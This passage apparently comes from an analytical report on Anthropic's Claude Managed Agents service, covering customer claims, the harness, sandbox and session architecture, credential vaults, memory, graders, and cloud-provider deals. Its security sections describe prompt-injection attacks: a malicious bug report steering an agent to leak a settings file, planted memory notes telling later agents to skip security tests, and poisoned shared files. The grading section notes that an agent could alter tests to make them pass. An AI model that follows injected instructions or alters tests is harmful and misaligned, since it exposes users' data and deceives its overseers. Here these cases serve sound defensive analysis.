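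Anthropic and the companies it quoted all had an interest in reporting good results. Anthropic chose whom to quote, so a customer whose project had stalled was unlikely to appear, and most of the companies were also promoting their own products that used Claude. Their statements are still evidence that experienced software companies preferred not to build this infrastructure themselves. Sentry's is probably the most informative, because Karunaratne also says the service removed the continuing work of maintaining an agent system. The "10x" figure is best read as a slogan, since most of the statements fit better with savings of weeks or a few months on suitable projects.

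### The internal test

Anthropic also reported that, in its own tests of structured file generation, Managed Agents succeeded more often than an ordinary prompting loop. The difference was at most 10 points and was largest on the hardest tasks.

The announcement attributes the gain to Managed Agents as a whole. On 6 May Anthropic moved the self-checking feature, which it calls outcomes, from research preview to public beta. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) credits the same gain to that feature. A customer who signed up for the ordinary beta in April therefore had no reason to expect the gain.

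The May announcement is a little more precise about file types, giving improvements of 8.4 percent for Word documents and 10.1 percent for PowerPoint presentations. It does not make clear whether these are percentage points or relative gains. If the standard loop succeeded half the time, a gain of 10.1 points would raise the rate to about 60 percent, while a relative gain of 10.1 percent would raise it to about 55 percent. Anthropic did not include the starting rate, the number of tasks or the model in either announcement.

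It also left out the cost. With outcomes, a separate grader reads each result and sends the agent back to fix whatever falls short, so the agent gets more attempts and uses more tokens. A fairer test would have given the standard loop the same token budget. It is also unclear whether the benchmark scored the files against the same criteria as the grader. If it did, the agent could revise its work against the marking scheme and ought to score higher. The improvement is plausible, since checking and revising usually helps, but how much a customer would gain per dollar is unknown.

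### Why Every moved its agent

Every, a media company that also makes AI software, reported on the service several times between April and October, in more detail than the launch material. Its first reaction was mixed. According to Ray Data Co's *Mini-Vibe Check* (2026), a set of notes on Every's article of 15 April, Dan Shipper of Every had an "oh shit" moment. The service would free his team to work on other problems, but it also let anyone buy skills that Every had spent months developing.

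Every began with Spiral, its writing tool. Marcus Moretti, who runs Spiral, reports in Every's *Inside Anthropic's 2026 Developer Conference* (2026) that his team set up a Managed Agent in an afternoon and used it the next day to power Spiral's API. That is faster than any of the launch customers claimed. But Spiral was already a working product with its own editorial rules, so hosting was probably a large part of the remaining work. The article is also partly critical of Anthropic, calling May's new features "nice but not groundbreaking" and recalling earlier complaints about slow models and restrictions on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program.

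The larger move came in October and involved a workplace agent. Every had first given each employee a personal assistant, an approach it later called "the wrong starting point". It decided to build agents that a team could share, each with a defined job.

The personal assistants had also been hard to keep running. ClawBeat's *Why We Handed Our Agent's Infrastructure to Anthropic* (2026), a machine-written summary of Every's own article, reports that Every ran dozens of OpenClaw agents on rented virtual machines. Engineers had to watch them constantly, repair them after crashes and sign them in again when their credentials expired. Conversations reset every day, and the agents had several overlapping memory systems. The replacement, Every Agent, works in Slack and runs on Managed Agents, which leaves Every's small team to work on what the agent can do and how people use it.

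These are the kind of infrastructure problems Anthropic had described, and Every had dealt with them itself before paying someone else to do so, so its account is stronger evidence than an estimate of how long a project might have taken. But Every replaced dozens of personal agents with one shared agent at the same time. A single shared agent needs less maintenance wherever it runs, so the new design probably accounts for part of the saving. Every also sells agents to other companies and had appeared in Anthropic's publicity in May.

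### Anthropic's own sales team

Anthropic used the service to sell Claude. In a 30 September article, Carl Johnson, a sales development leader at Anthropic, wrote that its sales operation could not keep up with tens of thousands of inquiries a month. People who filled out the contact form sometimes waited several days, often for an answer that was already in the documentation, such as the price of a plan.

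One engineer built the first version of a "buying agent" in a few weeks. It asks customers what they need, answers questions about price and security, and recommends a plan. Some customers then go straight to checkout, and others leave with an answer. The agent passes larger or more complicated deals to a salesperson, along with a record of the conversation. Sales staff edited the agent's instructions themselves and tried changes on a test version. About a week into internal testing, the team was on its seventh version and could return to an earlier one if a change went badly.

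Johnson writes that the agent now holds thousands of conversations a day. The customers it refers become sales opportunities more than twice as often as those who used the old form, and their deals close about five days faster.

The comparison probably makes the agent look better than it is, because the agent answers the easy questions before a salesperson sees them. If 1,000 people fill out the old form and 100 of them are serious buyers, the rate is 10 percent. If the agent answers 600 simple questions and passes on the other 400 people, including the same 100 buyers, the rate rises to 25 percent with no extra sales. Customers also choose whether to talk to the agent or a person, so the people who use it may differ from those who filled out the form. Total sales per thousand inquiries, before and after the agent was introduced, would be a better measure, but Johnson reports only the results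 for customers the agent passed on.

SaaStr's *How Anthropic Rebuilt Its Sales Org From Scratch When Demand Went Vertical* reports that Anthropic also reorganized its whole sales operation around AI in January, before Managed Agents was publicly available. Four months later, 54 percent of the year's new enterprise customers had signed up without a salesperson. Demand for Claude was rising quickly throughout, so it would be hard to separate the agent's effect from the effects of the reorganization and growing demand.

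The case is more convincing as evidence about infrastructure. A single engineer released an agent to the public within weeks, and it now handles a heavy load. The runtime cost must be tiny, since 5,000 three-minute conversations would cost $20 a day at the public price. But the engineer worked for the company that makes the service, and could presumably get help that an ordinary customer could not.

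### Other results, and a company that said no

Later success stories from Anthropic's customers focus less on the speed of development and more on how well the agents work. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, reported that its agents' completion rate rose about sixfold in tests when they could learn from past sessions. Because a completion rate cannot exceed 100 percent, the original rate must have been about 17 percent or lower. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* reports that Rakuten cut first-pass errors by 97 percent, but does not give the original number of errors.

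ABC Legal's employees had been running agents as scheduled tasks on their own computers, where nobody could easily see what they cost or whether they had run. Anthropic's *How ABC Legal turned every employee into a builder* reports that by July the company had more than 50 agents in production on the service, and that some had cut the cost of the human work they covered by up to about half. Other agents may have saved much less, but the company benefits from having shared records and billing in a single system however well the agents perform.

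Reports from companies that tried the service in production and gave it up are much harder to find. The clearest rejection came before deployment, from LiteLLM, whose software lets developers use models from many suppliers. LiteLLM considered Managed Agents for an internal agent and found it "close to what we wanted", but decided against it because it wanted to be able to change both the model and the harness. It built the agent on its own platform, which it also sells, so it had a commercial reason to prefer that option. Its objection was still accurate, because Managed Agents customers could choose among Claude models but could not use other companies' models.

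## How the service works, and what was added by June 2026

Like LiteLLM, Anthropic's engineers wanted to be able to change the harness, and this shaped their design. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an Anthropic engineering post from April 2026, describes an agent as three parts that the company can replace separately: the harness, the sandbox and the session, which is a lasting log of everything that happened in one run. The engineers first built all three as a single unit, and much of the later design responds to problems with that version.

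### The first design: everything in one container

At first, each session had one container, which held the harness, the files and the session record. This was simple to build because the harness could edit files directly and nobody had to design connections between separate services. Anthropic also says that earlier models could not manage several working environments at once, so a single one suited them.

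If the container failed, the session was lost. An agent that had spent 40 minutes fixing a bug would lose its half-edited code and the record of what it had tried. If the container stopped responding, an engineer had to recover it manually.

Finding the cause was difficult too. The engineers could see only the container's event stream, in which a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same. To tell them apart, someone had to open a command line inside the container. Anthropic says it essentially could not debug these failures, because the container often held customers' data.

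The container also held credentials alongside code that Claude had written, so a prompt injection could expose them. An attacker could then use them to start new sessions without the original session's restrictions.

The last problem was connecting Claude to customers' private networks. Many companies keep their code and databases in a virtual private cloud, a closed-off section of a cloud provider's network. Anthropic had designed its harness on the assumption that whatever Claude worked on was in the same container as the harness. To give Claude access to private resources, a customer therefore had to connect its network to Anthropic's or run the harness on its own systems.

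### How the separated design works

Anthropic moved the harness out of the container and put the session log outside both. Anthropic compares the result to an operating system. A program reads a file with the same command whether the file is on a 1970s disk or a modern solid-state drive, so engineers can replace the drive without rewriting the program. Similarly, Anthropic defined a few fixed calls between the parts so that it can change the parts themselves.

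| Call | What it does |
|---|---|
| `execute(name, input)` | Runs a tool, such as a command in the sandbox, and returns the result as text |
| `provision({resources})` | Creates a sandbox from a standard recipe |
| `emitEvent(id, event)` | Adds an event to the session log |
| `wake(sessionId)` | Starts a new harness for an existing session |
| `getSession(id)` | Retrieves the session's log |
| `getEvents()` | Retrieves a chosen stretch of the log |

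The first call matters most because it lets the harness treat the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting text back. Anthropic says the harness works the same way whether the sandbox is a container, a phone or a Pokémon emulator. This also removed the assumption that had kept Claude out of private networks, and Anthropic later let customers run the sandbox on their own machines.

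In the login example, the company's software starts a session, names the code repository and sends the bug report, which goes into the log. A harness reads the report from the log and calls Claude, which returns a request to run the tests. The harness records the request with `emitEvent` and passes it on with `execute`. The session has no sandbox yet, so the service creates one with `provision`, copies the repository into it and runs the tests. Three tests fail, and the harness records that result and returns it to Claude, which then reads and edits the login file.

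Suppose the sandbox crashes during the next test run. The harness passes the error to Claude as the result of the tool call, as it would for a mistyped command. If Claude tries again, the service builds a new sandbox. The log and the harness survive the crash, but the edited login file may be lost, because the new sandbox starts from the repository and the agent had not yet submitted its change. Anthropic saves a container's state when a session goes idle, but does not say whether it also does so while the agent is working. Claude can redo the edit because its earlier request is in the log.

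If the harness crashes instead, the sandbox still holds the edited file. The service starts another harness with `wake`, which loads the log with `getSession` and continues from the last event. The old harness held nothing that needed saving. If both the harness and the sandbox fail, the service can restart the work from the log, although the agent may have to repeat some of it.

A crash is harder to handle when it comes after an action but before the harness records the result. Suppose the harness sends a request to open a pull request (a proposed change for a programmer to review) and crashes before recording the reply. The replacement harness finds a request with no result. Repeating a test run is harmless, but repeating this request could open a second pull request. Anthropic's post does not explain how the service handles this. A customer whose agents send emails or make payments would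 want its own tools to recognize a repeated request.

### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

One defense against stolen keys is to give the agent a key with few permissions. Anthropic thought this was not enough, because it relies on a guess about what Claude could do with a limited key, and Claude keeps getting more capable. Anthropic therefore decided that code in the sandbox should have no way to reach the keys.

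When the service creates the sandbox, it uses the customer's access token to copy the code repository. It then sets up Git, the program that tracks versions of the code, so that the agent can fetch and submit changes without handling the token. Anthropic writes that it puts the token in Git's local settings, which could suggest that the agent might find it there. The developer reference *Managed Agents* describes a safer arrangement where a proxy authenticates requests after they leave the sandbox, and code inside the sandbox cannot read the token.

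Git can submit the repaired code but cannot open the pull request, so the agent uses GitHub's server for MCP (Model Context Protocol), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The GitHub credential is in a vault, a store of one user's credentials that Anthropic keeps outside the sandbox. When Claude calls the GitHub tool, the call goes to a proxy along with the session's token. The proxy uses that token to find the credential in the vault and then calls GitHub, so neither the sandbox nor the harness receives the credential.

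Vaults worked this way for MCP tools from the start. Command-line programs were harder to support, because many expect a key in an environment variable, a setting that any program in the sandbox can read. Anthropic added support for them on 9 June, according to Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026). The sandbox holds a placeholder instead of the key, according to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*. When a program sends a request containing the placeholder to a host the customer has approved, the service swaps in the real key as the request leaves. If an attacker tricks the agent into sending the key to an unapproved site, the attacker receives only the placeholder.

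This protection has gaps. If a customer allows every host, the same trick could deliver the real key. Some services exchange a key for a temporary token, which arrives in the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises customers to make that exchange themselves and put the resulting token in the vault. Programs that use the key to compute a signature, as some of Amazon's do, fail because they use the placeholder instead.

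Tech Times points out that an agent under an attacker's influence could also do damage without seeing a key, by misusing an approved tool within its permissions. For example, a malicious bug report might contain instructions to copy a private settings file into a public GitHub discussion. The proxy would add the credential to that request as it would to any other.

Limited permissions, which Anthropic had considered insufficient, are the main protection against this kind of attack, but they can be hard to arrange. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* lists the same permission for copying a private repository as for opening a pull request, so a customer who follows it also lets an agent that only needs to read the code propose changes. *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, an April security review by hi120ki, found that a vault could not narrow a credential's permissions. If a Slack credential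 allowed both reading and posting, the customer had to get a more limited one from Slack.

Customers could set rules for each tool. For example, they could let an agent read Notion pages freely, require it to ask a person before creating one, and block it from deleting any. By default, the sandbox could reach almost any website, but customers could restrict this.

The review's greater concern was companies with many users. A workspace is where a company groups its agents and credentials, and anyone with an API key for one could use every vault in it. In hi120ki's example, Bob starts a session with Alice's vault, and the agent can then read and change everything Alice can in Notion. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses one person's authority on behalf of another. The June version of Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* still warned that vaults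 were open to the whole workspace. hi120ki released a free program that lets users register only their own credentials and picks the matching vault for each session.

Customers also cannot install their own security monitoring on the machines, because Anthropic controls them. If an agent installs a malicious software package, the log records the installation but not which files the package's code opens afterwards. A company could monitor that on its own servers.

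### Why the log is separate from the context window

The log keeps every event, while the harness chooses which of them go into the context window.

Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, has a context window of 1 million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. The busier session priced earlier, with 60 requests an hour that each added 2,000 tokens, would fill that window in a little over eight hours. An agent that reads long documents would fill it much sooner.

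The harness then has to summarize or drop something before it is clear what the agent will need later. Suppose the bug report mentioned that an old phone app depends on the login page's error codes. If the summary leaves that out, the agent may change the codes and break the app. A harness that had kept only the summary could not recover the warning, but in Managed Agents the harness can retrieve the original text with `getEvents`, for example by fetching the events just before a particular edit. It can also rearrange what it retrieves before passing it to Claude, so that more of each request qualifies for the lower cached price.

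The harness or the model can therefore recover details that a bad summary left out, but only if it looks for them. An agent that has lost the warning about error codes has no obvious reason to search for it. Anthropic reports no figures on how often agents go back to older events or whether doing so improves their work.

Anthropic keeps transcripts on its servers until the customer deletes them. For that reason, its *Claude Managed Agents overview* excludes the service from its zero-retention terms and from the agreements Anthropic signs under HIPAA, the US law on health data. These exclusions rule out some customers, such as a hospital that wants to use the service for patients' records.

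### Faster first responses

In the first design, Claude could not start until the container was ready. The service had to create it, copy the repository, start the harness and fetch any waiting events, even for a question that required no code. Now that the parts are separate, a harness can call Claude as soon as it has read the log.

Anthropic measured the effect on time to first token, the wait between accepting a task and producing the first piece of a response. The median fell by about 60 percent. The 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5 percent of sessions exceed, fell by more than 90 percent.

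Those starting times are made up, because Anthropic published only the percentages. The post also omits how many sessions Anthropic measured, what tasks they involved, how many needed a sandbox, and whether the same model ran before and after the change. In June, Anthropic said the figures came from its own testing, so customers' results may differ.

The larger drop among the slowest sessions is plausible. Copying a huge repository takes far longer than copying a small one, so setup probably accounted for most of the longest waits.

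If an agent does need a sandbox, some of the wait is only postponed. Suppose setup takes 20 seconds and Claude needs 5 seconds to choose its first command. In the old design, the command ran after 25 seconds. In the design Anthropic described in April, the service creates the sandbox when Claude first asks for it. The command still runs after 25 seconds, but the user sees a response much earlier. By June, Anthropic was describing a sandbox that starts up while Claude is thinking, which would cut the wait to 20 seconds. Five seconds hardly matter in an overnight bug fix. The change matters more for an agent like Anthropic's sales agent, where a person is waiting and many questions require no code.

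### Should the model's maker run the harness?

Anthropic argues that it should run the harness because harnesses go out of date when models change. Its example is the "context anxiety" described earlier, where resets that had helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 hindered Claude Opus 4.5. The dates in the two models' version names, 29 September and 1 November 2025, are less than five weeks apart.

Programmers write a harness around what they believe the model cannot do, and no error message appears when a belief stops being true. With Opus 4.5, the resets still worked as written and the agent still finished its tasks, so a company could notice the harm only by running its tests with and without the resets.

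Anthropic is well placed to do that work because it can test a harness on a model before the model's release, and one fix reaches every customer. Outside companies, like the team in the Berkeley-led study that kept old models running, get less warning before a release.

But the harness in the example was Anthropic's own, and it went stale even though Anthropic also made the model. Making the model probably did help the engineers find the problem quickly. The example also supports letting Anthropic maintain the harness more than it supports letting Anthropic run it. Agent SDK customers already had a harness that improved along with Claude Code, and they ran it on their own machines. With Managed Agents, they no longer have to install the updates.

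Some customers would rather install updates themselves. Anthropic warns that it may refine the service's behavior between releases. Even if a customer keeps an agent on the same model, a change in how the harness summarizes old work could disrupt an agent that had been running well. With a library, the customer can test a new version before adopting it. Customers of the hosted service don't have to rebuild the harness when they switch models, but Anthropic still expects them to rerun their tests.

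Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, because it sells tokens and its harness affects how many each step uses. It has reasons to keep bills reasonable, since customers can leave, and it built caching and summarizing into the harness. But a company that pays for the tokens has a stronger motive to cut their use than Anthropic does.

The argument is most convincing for a company with a fairly ordinary agent and few engineers to spare, and much weaker for one whose product depends on an unusual harness. Anthropic partly agrees. Its engineers write that harnesses built for one kind of task excel in narrow fields, and Bhat and He say writing your own loop makes sense for an agent that needs full customization.

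### Memory, added in April

Anthropic added the following features in the service's first two months. The last column gives their status in the documentation as of November 2026.

| Feature | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Vaults for MCP credentials | April, with the launch | Beta |
| Memory | 23 April | Beta |
| Outcomes | 6 May, after a research preview | Beta |
| Multi-agent coordination | 6 May, after a research preview | Beta |
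| Dreaming | 6 May | Limited research preview |
| Scheduled runs | 9 June | Beta |
| Vaults for environment variables | 9 June | Beta |

Any customer can use the beta features, but customers must apply for access to dreaming. Anthropic may change dreaming in ways that break customers' software, with as little as a week's notice.

A customer adds memory to a session by attaching a memory store, a collection of text documents that appears as a folder in the sandbox. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that the agent reads and writes these documents with its usual file tools. Anthropic chose this form because it had found that agents use memory best through tools they already use. For example, the bug-fixing agent could note that the login tests fail unless a test database is running, so it would not have to rediscover this in the next night's session.

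A session can use up to eight stores, each with up to 10,000 documents. A company might give all its agents a read-only store of coding rules, and give each team another store that the team's agents can add to. Anthropic records which agent and session each memory came from. Old versions remain available for at least 30 days, so a programmer can find a bad entry and restore the earlier text.

Memory also lets an attack outlast the session in which it happened. Agents can write to a memory store unless the customer makes it read-only. Agentic AI's developer guide warns that hidden instructions in a web page or a user's message could lead the agent to save malicious content, which agents would trust in later sessions. If text in a bug report led the agent to note that the security tests were obsolete, agents might skip those tests in every later repair. Making the store read-only prevents this,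 but agents can then no longer save what they learn to it.

### Outcomes, multi-agent coordination and dreaming, added in May

In outcomes, the grader checks the agent's work against a rubric, a list of criteria that the customer writes. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* explains that the grader scores each criterion separately. The default limit is three rounds, and the highest limit allowed is 20. The agent stops at the limit even if its work has not passed.

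The grader has its own context window and cannot see the reasoning of the agent that did the work, according to Anthropic's *Outcomes*. Plausible but mistaken reasoning by the agent is therefore less likely to affect the grade. For the login bug, the rubric might require that all the tests pass and that the agent has not changed them, because altering a test is an easy way to make it pass. Vague criteria produce inconsistent grades. Anthropic gives "The data looks good" as an example of a bad criterion and suggests instead checking for a price column that contains numbers. The grader is also a language model, so it may miss the same mistakes as the agent.

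Wisedocs used outcomes to check its document reviews against internal guidelines. It told Anthropic that reviews ran 50 percent faster and still met its standards, but it did not give an error rate.

Netflix uses multi-agent coordination to search the logs of hundreds of software builds for recurring problems, with several agents reading batches in parallel. In Every's Spiral, the lead agent runs on Haiku, Anthropic's small, cheap model, and delegates drafting to agents running on the more capable Opus.

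Each agent has its own conversation, which Anthropic calls a thread. According to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, the agents all share one sandbox, one set of files and the session's vault credentials. A lead agent can have up to 25 threads at a time, and the agents it delegates to cannot delegate further.

Sharing files makes it easy for agents to hand over work, but it also weakens the separation between them. A customer can give GitHub access to one agent and withhold it from another that reads bug reports from strangers. A stranger could still trick the second agent into leaving a file with malicious instructions, which the first might read and follow. If the shared sandbox crashes, every agent loses its workspace.

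Anthropic has since extended the feature with a configuration format dated 1 October, which it now recommends over the one from May. With the new format, the lead agent can write a program that runs many agents in stages and combines their results. It can also consult another model, at least as capable as its own, while still doing the work itself.

Dreaming tidies memory between sessions. Agents add notes one at a time, so a store fills with duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a job in which Claude reads one memory store and the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions. Claude merges the duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds patterns it finds across sessions, such as a mistake that several agents have made. Everything the agents "learn" is text in the store, and the model does not change.

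A dreaming job takes a few minutes to a few hours. It produces a second memory store and leaves the original unchanged. The customer can inspect the new store, then attach it to later sessions or delete it. When Anthropic announced the feature in May, it said dreaming could also update memory automatically. Letting the customer inspect the changes first is safer, because a false note would be harder to spot once Claude had merged it into a summary.

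Customers pay the normal token rates for dreaming. If 100 sessions had transcripts of 120,000 tokens each, Claude would read 12 million tokens. At Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million, reading them once without caching would cost $48, not including output. Anthropic recommends starting with a small batch.

### Scheduled runs, added in June

Anthropic began letting customers run agents on a schedule the same day it added the new vault feature. It suggests using this for nightly data updates or weekly compliance checks. Actively AI, which makes research tools for sales teams, had built its own scheduler and replaced it with Anthropic's. Claude Code's scheduled routines are a separate product.

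The customer writes the schedule in cron format, a notation for repeated computer jobs. Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments* explains that each run starts a new session, so an agent needs a memory store to remember work from the previous run. To spread the load on its servers, Anthropic may delay a run by up to 15 percent of the interval between runs, with a maximum of nine minutes.

If the customer has reached its limit on new sessions when a run is due, the service records the failure and waits for the next scheduled time without retrying. A nightly bug-fixing job would then not run until the following night unless someone noticed and started it by hand.

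A customer can also cap the cost of each run. The cap applies to each run separately, so an agent that runs nightly with a $20 cap could cost up to $600 in a 30-day month.

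## Cloud providers as suppliers, sellers and rivals

Most of a Managed Agents bill is for tokens, which Anthropic generates largely on other companies' computers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply much of that computing, and they also resell Claude and compete with Anthropic for customers.

### Computing that Anthropic has to pay for

Anthropic's 6 April announcement, which contained the $30 billion figure, was mainly about a deal with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of computing capacity, starting in 2027 and built on Google's AI chips, known as TPUs. The industry measures large data centers by the electricity they draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. InterCapital puts the deal at about 3.5 gigawatts between 2027 and 2031. Another April agreement gave Anthropic up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, and Anthropic still called Amazon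 its primary cloud provider.

Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's chips. It says this lets it match each job to the most suitable chip and makes the service more resilient. Having several suppliers probably also helps Anthropic negotiate, because each one knows that it can place its next order elsewhere. Anthropic has much less freedom with orders it has already placed.

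The amended prospectus of 2 November lists the minimum Anthropic must spend with each company. The yearly averages come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), a newsletter's analysis of the filing.

| Supplier | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
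| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

The total is $276.2 billion, a little under a third of all the computing and infrastructure Anthropic has signed for. The annual averages add up to about $34 billion, half of what Anthropic would take in over a year at its third-quarter pace.

The Google minimum had risen by almost $7 billion in a week. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) put the total owed to the three companies at $269 billion or more when Anthropic first published the prospectus on 26 October. Anthropic and Google amended their contract through October, which may explain the increase.

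Anthropic owes these amounts "regardless of actual usage", according to the filing. If it bought only $90 billion of services from Amazon by April 2036, it would still owe up to $20 billion for services it had not used. Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic can end the contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. Under the Microsoft contract, Anthropic can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft does not deliver.

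The minimums exclude a further purchase of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 from suppliers including Google, which Anthropic estimates will cost $125 billion to $150 billion. This purchase probably overlaps with the deal announced on 6 April, although the capacity in that deal was due to start arriving a year earlier.

So far Anthropic has more often had too little computing capacity than too much. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, the company has sought more capacity than cloud providers were willing to supply. Contracted capacity can also arrive late. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was behind schedule.

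Computing capacity was scarce across the industry, so these shortages are not evidence that any provider held back capacity to protect its own products. But a cloud provider with too few chips has to choose among Anthropic, its other customers and its own AI work, and Anthropic has little influence over that choice.

### Suppliers that own part of the company

Google and Amazon also finance Anthropic. Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares under an agreement signed in March and has offered up to $20 billion more, on conditions that include revenue targets. Amazon bought about $5 billion of the same shares and has offered up to $15 billion more. Amazon's additional money becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity, so part of the investment depends on Anthropic's growth as Amazon's customer.

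Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth roughly $74 billion on paper, based on a February valuation that investors have since more than doubled. Rijo reports that in one quarter of the first half of 2026, Amazon booked more income from its Anthropic investment than it earned from advertising.

As a shareholder, Amazon benefits when Anthropic sells Claude directly, even though its cloud business would rather make the sale itself. The size of that gain gives Amazon a reason not to compete too aggressively. Amazon's stake does not give it control, because the agreements cap its ownership at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent, although each investor can waive its own cap.

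Under an older arrangement, Amazon holds $6.2 billion of interest-free loans to Anthropic and also owes Anthropic money under their commercial agreements. When the loans fall due, Amazon can recover them by paying Anthropic less under some of those agreements.

Microsoft owns shares too, and Zinner notes that all three companies buy Claude for their own use or products. This makes it harder to judge demand from other customers. In June, the research firm PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic's revenue a quality score of 9.2, the highest among the five AI companies it compared. PitchBook warned that it would cut the score materially if spending by existing customers looked much weaker excluding Google and Amazon.

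### Why customers buy Claude through a cloud provider

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the three companies' marketplaces, according to the prospectus. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so if that share held throughout, marketplace sales came to roughly $16 billion.

Convenience explains some of this, since customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, can add Claude without taking on a new supplier. Spending commitments probably matter too. Large companies often promise to spend a minimum amount with a cloud provider in return for discounts, much as Anthropic has done on a far larger scale.

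The company with the overnight bug-fixing agent might have promised to spend $1 million with AWS this year but be on course to spend only $900,000. If the agent runs 100 one-hour sessions a night, each like the busier session priced earlier, it uses about $69,000 of tokens a year. If the company buys those tokens through AWS, they can count towards the $100,000 it would otherwise have to spend on something else or forfeit, whereas buying them directly from Anthropic would be an extra cost.

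The cloud providers earn much more from supplying Anthropic than from selling Claude. They keep roughly an eighth to a fifth of each Claude sale, according to the anonymous estimate that Axios reported. At the third-quarter pace, their share would be about $4 billion to $7 billion a year, while Anthropic's minimum payments for computing average $34 billion a year.

Selling Claude still gives a provider the customer's account, which supplying chips does not. The provider sends the invoice, negotiates the discount, and can suggest another model when the contract comes up for renewal.

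### One agent, bought in four ways

The company with the bug-fixing agent keeps its code on AWS. By December 2026 it could buy a Claude agent in at least four ways.

| | Own harness with Claude on Bedrock | Managed Agents from Anthropic | Claude Platform on AWS | Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bills the customer | AWS | Anthropic | AWS | AWS |
| Who runs the harness | The customer | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS |
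| Where the agent's code runs | The customer's machines | Anthropic's containers, unless the customer hosts the sandbox | Anthropic's containers | The customer's AWS account |
| Who holds the session log | The customer | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS |
| Who processes the model requests | AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS |

A company that uses its own harness builds and maintains the agent itself and buys everything else from AWS. Anthropic supplies the model but may have little direct contact with the people using it.

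If the company moves the agent to Managed Agents and pays Anthropic directly, AWS no longer sells it the tokens or hosts the agent. Anthropic holds the transcripts, manages the credentials and answers the company's questions when a session fails. AWS still stores the code, but only as one of the systems the agent connects to.

The third arrangement began on 11 May, when AWS (2026) opened the Claude Platform on AWS to all customers. Anthropic operates the platform and processes the data outside AWS's security boundary, but customers sign in with their AWS credentials and pay through AWS. AWS says it was the first cloud provider to offer Anthropic's own platform in this way. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*, all spending on the platform counts towards a customer's existing AWS commitment.

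Anthropic also promised AWS customers "the full set" of its features, with new ones arriving the same day as on its own platform. But AWS's *Feature support*, in the documentation from that month, says that outcomes and multi-agent sessions were not available, although Anthropic had opened both to its direct customers on 6 May. On AWS, the bug-fixing company could not have used the separate grader to check that the agent had left the tests alone.

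Sessions also ended after six hours unless the customer's software renewed its credentials. Without renewal, an agent that started work at 10 p.m. would have stopped at 4 a.m.

AWS collects payment for the service but describes it as a third-party offering outside AWS's own security certifications, and tells customers to check whether Anthropic meets their requirements. It directs customers with HIPAA-covered health data to Claude on Bedrock. A company with a negotiated Bedrock discount has to arrange a new one before it switches, because Anthropic will not apply the new discount to earlier purchases.

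The fourth arrangement is the newest and changes the most. In December AWS released a preview of Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock. AWS operates the service, which Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) describes as Anthropic's harness with AWS's security and controls. According to oaoage's *Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a Japanese summary of the launch notice, the agent's tools and code run in the customer's own AWS account, and its inputs and outputs stay inside AWS. The customer sets permissions for each agent and session with the same AWS tools it uses for everything else.

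AWS charges nothing extra for the service, but the customer pays for Claude and for whatever AWS resources the agent uses. Anthropic's fee of eight cents an hour includes the container, so AWS isn't necessarily cheaper. For the bug-fixing company, Anthropic's fee comes to about $2,900 a year, compared with $69,000 for tokens, so any difference in hosting costs is unlikely to decide which service it buys.

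The location of the data may well decide which version a customer chooses. A bank that cannot let code leave its AWS account could use the Bedrock version but not Anthropic's fully hosted one. On 2 December, Amazon also announced Claude models for customers' own data centers, running on equipment that AWS installs and operates. It named the Turkish bank Akbank and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras among the organizations looking to use this.

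In the Bedrock version, Anthropic gets no hourly fee and does not hold customers' session logs, and AWS manages the account. But Anthropic can sell tokens to companies that would never have used its own servers, and their agents still run on Anthropic's harness.

### The competing agent services

Amazon was already working on agents with OpenAI when Managed Agents appeared. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (27 February 2026) announced the two companies' joint system for running long agent tasks on AWS. OpenAI said that agents reason well and that the harder part is running them reliably across real systems, which is much how Anthropic described the problem six weeks later.

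On 28 April, 20 days after Anthropic's launch, OpenAI (2026) and AWS announced Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, which combines OpenAI's models with the harness from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Amazon (2026) said customers could focus on what their agents should do and leave the infrastructure to the service, which is almost exactly Anthropic's sales pitch. But the service launched in a limited preview, whereas Anthropic had opened its beta to any developer. In November, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)* still labeled it a preview.

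AWS's more general product is Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a set of tools for building and running agents with any model. On 17 June AWS made a managed harness for it generally available. According to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Managed Agent Harness Now Generally Available* (Ishikawa, 2026), a developer can configure the model, tools, skills and instructions and have an agent running within minutes.

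| Service | Launch | Models | Where the agent's code runs |
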